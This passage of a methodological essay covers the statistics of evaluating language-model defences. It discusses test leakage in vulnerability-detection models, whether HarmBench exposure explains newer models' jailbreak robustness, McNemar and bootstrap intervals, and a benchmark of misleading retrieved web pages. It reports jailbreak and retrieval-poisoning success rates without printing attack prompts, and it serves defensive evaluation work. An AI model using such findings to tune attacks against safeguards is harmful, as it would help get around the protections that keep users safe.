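Evertz and colleagues did this with CodeT5+, a language model for code, which they trained to recognise functions with security flaws. For each of three public datasets, they used 60% of the functions for training and 20% for testing. They then trained five more versions, adding 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the test functions to the training data. Leaking 20% of the test set raised F1 by the 0.08 to 0.11 mentioned earlier, and the score kept rising almost linearly as they leaked more.

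If a leaked function helps the model only with that function, the score should rise in proportion to the number of functions leaked. If it also helps with similar functions, the first 20% leaked should raise the score more than the last 20%. The line is nearly straight, which fits the first pattern better. If that pattern holds, removing the leaked functions from the test would recover most of the true score. This is only a rough guide, however, because F1 isn't a simple average over functions.

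Adding test functions also gives the model more training data, but the first 20% of them increases the total by less than 7%, which is unlikely to raise F1 by 0.1. Adding the same number of new functions from outside the test set would have shown whether the extra data mattered. This control is more important when testing a defence, because even a few hundred additional attacks of any kind might help.

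When introducing the experiment, Evertz and colleagues write that leakage occurs in 57% of the 72 papers they surveyed. Their detailed count is higher, at 47 papers, or 65%. They found leakage throughout 15 of these papers and in part of the work in another five. They classified the other 27 as only "likely" to have the problem, for instance because the test data were online before a model's training data were collected. Their definition is also broader than overlap between attack and defence, because it covers both contaminated test data and training data that would not normally be available in practice.

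Evertz and colleagues present their experiment as an illustration, not as an estimate for other tasks, so the two results together don't show that more than half of these papers report scores inflated by about 0.1. They also looked for signs that seven existing models had memorised PrimeVul, one of the three datasets. They gave each model the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes. No model completed any of them, even approximately.

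That is encouraging, but the probe may not be sensitive enough to find memorisation. Evertz and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 full commit messages, and it still reproduced none of the originals. If the messages in the probe were among those 1,000, a model can be trained on a text and still show no sign of memorisation in the probe.

### Did HarmBench make newer models look safer?

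Researchers have also used deliberate exposure to defend a robustness result. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 jailbreak methods against ten language models, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. The most robust models were o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since superseded. Their developers could have trained them on HarmBench, which had been public since early 2024, so Xu and colleagues checked for this in two ways.

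First, they repeated the attacks with new harmful requests that had little overlap with HarmBench in wording or meaning. Second, they fine-tuned two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench to find out whether exposure could make them as robust as the newer ones. These are the attack success rates, averaged over the 13 methods:

| Models | HarmBench requests | New requests |
|---|---|---|
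| The two older models | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| The same models, fine-tuned on HarmBench | 32.1% | 32.6% |
| o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8% | 22.8% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that recent gains in robustness come mainly from better data, alignment and adversarial testing, not from benchmark leakage. They point out that the fine-tuned models still fail considerably more often than the newer ones.

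The results don't support the word "mainly". Fine-tuning closes 27.9 points (69%) of the newer models' 40.2-point advantage over the older ones on HarmBench, and 26.1 points (73%) of their 36.0-point advantage on the new requests. The remaining gap suggests that exposure of this kind doesn't explain the whole advantage, but it is no reason to think that exposure explains less than half.

The results also don't show that exposure explains 69% of the newer models' robustness. The fine-tuned models did about equally well on HarmBench and on requests they had never seen, so they had probably learned to refuse harmful requests in general, which is the purpose of safety training. To separate this effect from that of exposure to HarmBench, Xu and colleagues would have needed to fine-tune the same older models on an equal number of harmful requests from another collection. If this had narrowed the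 gap as much, exposure to HarmBench would explain very little. Counting how many harmless requests the models refused would also have helped to rule out excessive refusal.

The first check is better evidence for their conclusion. When the requests changed, the newer models' advantage shrank only from 40.2 to 36.0 points, so familiarity with the HarmBench requests may explain about a tenth of it. But the attack methods stayed the same, and most were already public. If developers had trained their models to resist these methods, the advantage from that training would remain in the test with new requests. A full check would change the requests and the methods separately.

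The choice of newer models also affects the result. The attacks succeeded 37% of the time on average against the six models that Xu and colleagues count as newer, compared with 32.1% against the older models after fine-tuning. DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-235B were no more robust than the older models, at about 62% each, although their developers also had access to HarmBench. This supports Xu and colleagues, because it means a public benchmark doesn't automatically make later models robust to it. But it also means their conclusion applies to a few successful models rather than to newer models in general.

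Xu and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-7B as older than HarmBench, but the technical report they cite for the model dates from December 2024. If the model had already trained on HarmBench, further training on HarmBench would have less effect than it would on a model that had not seen it.

More seriously, the 13 success rates printed for fine-tuned Mistral on HarmBench are identical to those for fine-tuned Qwen on the new requests. This is almost certainly a copying error, but it is unclear which set is correct. If we exclude both, the remaining results are for fine-tuned Qwen on HarmBench and fine-tuned Mistral on the new requests. In each case, fine-tuning closes about 56% of the gap to the newer models, which is lower than the earlier estimate.

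### Testing paired outcomes

All these estimates come from limited samples of attacks, so a gain could be due to chance. Because both versions of the system faced the same attacks, the evaluator should check for this by comparing their results on each attack.

McNemar's test is designed for such pairs. It ignores the attacks that both versions stopped and those that neither stopped, because these say nothing about which version is better. If b is the number of attacks that only the defended system stopped, and c is the number that only the undefended system stopped, the test statistic is:

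(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If b + c is below about 25, an exact binomial test is safer. The number c can be above zero because a defence can do damage. For example, a spelling corrector might change a rare but correct word into the wrong one.

These two invented defences have the same gain on the same 200 attacks:

| Defence | Stopped only with the defence (b) | Stopped only without it (c) | Gain | McNemar statistic | 95% interval for the gain |
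|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 14 | 8 points | 5.8 | 2 to 14 points |
| Second | 60 | 44 | 8 points | 2.5 | −2 to 18 points |

Only the first gain is significant. The second defence changes many more outcomes in both directions, so its net benefit could more easily be due to chance. Two totals such as "60% stopped without the defence, 68% with it" don't show this difference, so evaluators should publish b and c, or the result for every attack.

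A significant McNemar result means that the defence probably helps on attacks like those in the test, but the gain may still depend on the overlap. Checking this requires comparing the gain on overlapping attacks with the gain on the others, and such comparisons are less precise.

In the example with 1,000 attacks, those gains were 25 and 20 points. If the defence never did any damage, c is zero in both groups and the estimate is as precise as it can be with these gains. The standard error of the 5-point difference is then 2.7 points, and its 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 10.3. Multiplying by the 40% share of overlapping attacks gives an interval of −0.1 to 4.1 for the part of the 22-point gain that overlap explains. Even with 1,000 attacks, the evaluator can't rule out that overlap contributed nothing. The calculation also still assumes that the two groups would have had equal gains without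 overlap, and no interval of this kind allows for that being wrong.

Deliberate exposure requires training a new model for each condition, so chance differences between training runs also affect the result. The developers of HiveTraceGuard-Pro report an F1 score of 0.852 for their released model on altered Russian prompts, but an average of 0.844 over three training runs, with a spread of 0.011. An exposure effect of 0.01 measured with one run per condition would be hard to distinguish from chance. Evertz and colleagues measured a much larger effect and found it on all three datasets.

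### Resampling attacks, sources and families

A bootstrap is a more flexible way to calculate an interval. The evaluator draws a new sample of the same size from the test items, with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. The evaluator then recalculates the gain on that sample and repeats both steps thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the recalculated gains. To compare two defences, the evaluator uses the same resampled items for both, which keeps each item's two results paired.

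Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) used this method in *Counter-GEO-Bench* to test defences against misleading web pages. In their test, a language model answers a question from five retrieved pages, one of which contains a false claim written to look authoritative. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 55.7% of the time. They resampled their 247 questions 10,000 times to get an interval for each defence's effect. Granite Guardian, a general guardrail, reduced attack success by 1.7 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 4.0, so it may not have helped. Their own detector, C-GEO Guard, reduced it by 26.5 points, with an interval from 23.8 to 29.3.

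The second interval is narrow, but it comes from resampling the questions, so it covers only how much the result might change with other questions. C-GEO Guard learned from attacks produced by the same procedure as those in the test, though for different questions, and resampling can't estimate how the result would change if someone else wrote the attacks.

Zheng and colleagues also measured the effect of changing the model that wrote the test attacks. The detector reduced attack success by 47.6% in relative terms when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the attacks, and by 60.4% when GPT 5.5 wrote them for the same 247 questions. Dividing the original interval by the undefended success rate gives a range of roughly 43% to 53%, so the GPT 5.5 result is well outside it. The change happened to favour the detector, and it is good evidence that the detector doesn't depend on Sonnet's style. But it also shows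 that changing the source of the attacks can move a result well beyond a narrow interval.

To include this uncertainty, the evaluator resamples whole sources or attack families instead of individual prompts, including all of a source's or family's prompts each time it is drawn. For the reuse effect, the evaluator should use the same draw in all four tests of the crossed design.

Resampling families instead of prompts can greatly widen the interval. Suppose a test contains 1,000 prompts from each of three jailbreak families, and the defence's gains on them are 40, 20 and 6 points, an average of 22. If the defence never makes an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed, resampling prompts within each family gives an interval of about 21 to 23 points. Resampling families gives 6 to 40 points, the range of the three results. Even this is too narrow, because resampling can only draw those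 three families. A standard t-interval based on the three family gains runs from −20 to 64 points.

More prompts would not help much, because prompts from the same family tend to succeed or fail together. If ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a family, and each family has m prompts, then N prompts carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

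With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 30 independent ones. Collecting a million prompts from the same three families would keep that number at about 30, while adding three new families of 1,000 prompts each would double it.

The narrow interval is still correct for those three families, and a company worried about exactly those attacks might need nothing more. The wide interval belongs with a claim about jailbreaks in general. With fewer than about ten families, no single interval will be reliable, so it is usually better to report the result for each family as well.

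In Xu and colleagues' results, older models fine-tuned on HarmBench still failed 12.3 points more often than newer models. This gap is the main argument against exposure as a full explanation, but it is uncertain if the 13 attack methods count as 13 observations. Its 95% interval, calculated from the published rates, then runs from about −1 to 26 points. One method, LLM-Adaptive, contributes 5.2 of the 12.3 points, because it succeeded 68% of the time against the fine-tuned older models and never against the newer ones.

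The more favourable estimate is just as uncertain. The newer models' advantage fell by 4.2 points when the requests changed, but the interval for that fall runs from about −8 to 16. For individual methods, the change ranged from a 37-point fall to a 35-point rise. It is therefore unclear whether exposure to the HarmBench requests matters for jailbreak methods beyond those tested.

### Deciding what to claim

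An evaluator should decide before the test how large a reuse effect must be to change the claim. If that threshold is five points, the effect is large when its whole interval lies above five, small when its whole interval lies below five, and uncertain otherwise. An estimated effect of three points with an interval from −6 to 12 is therefore uncertain, even though the estimate is below the threshold. Overlap is high when the defence's resource covers much more of the attack than an independently made resource would.

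The evaluator should check what the defence reads before using the table, because a small reuse effect doesn't rule out grant inflation.

| Overlap | Reuse effect | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large | Much of the gain depends on the shared resource | Lead with the mismatched gain, and limit the matched gain to attacks built from that resource |
| High | Small | The defence shares the resource but doesn't depend on it much | Claim robustness to the kinds of attack tested, after checking that the mismatched attacks really differ |
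| High | Uncertain | The test has too few sources or families, or their results vary too much | Make no general claim yet, and add families before adding prompts |
| Low | Large | The search missed a common generator or paraphrases, or the two resources differ in kind | Look for the link, and use the mismatched gain until something else explains the effect |
| Low | Small | There is no sign of dependence | Claim robustness to the kinds of attack tested |
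| Low | Uncertain | A low count of matches is the only reassurance | Report the mismatched gain with its interval, and don't treat low overlap as proof of independence |

If the evaluator could only remove the overlapping attacks and rescore the defence, the effect of reuse is still unmeasured and belongs in the "uncertain" rows. A small change in the score is weak evidence that reuse had little effect, particularly when the overlap was a small part of the test or the score was already close to 100%.

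A published result needs enough detail for readers to find the right row themselves. This model paragraph uses invented figures for two spelling correctors built from separate lists:

The first corrector uses list A, a public collection of 5,000 English misspellings. The second uses list B, which other people compiled from different texts. The same procedure produced both correctors, and each list also supplies one attack. List A covers 9% of the misspellings in the list B attack, and list B covers 12% of those in the list A attack. Testing each corrector against each attack gives four tests, all on the same 1,000 film reviews. The correctors reduced attack success by an average of 38 percentage points when the attack used the same list (95% interval 33 to 43) and 16 points when it used the other list (10 to 22). The difference of 22 points (14 to 30) is the reuse effect. The intervals come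 from resampling the 40 text collections behind the two lists. A check of the logs confirmed that the correctors received only the misspelt reviews. The results support a gain of about 16 points against ordinary English misspellings from sources that the corrector's builders did not use, but they don't support a claim about other languages, lookalike characters or attackers who adapt to the corrector.
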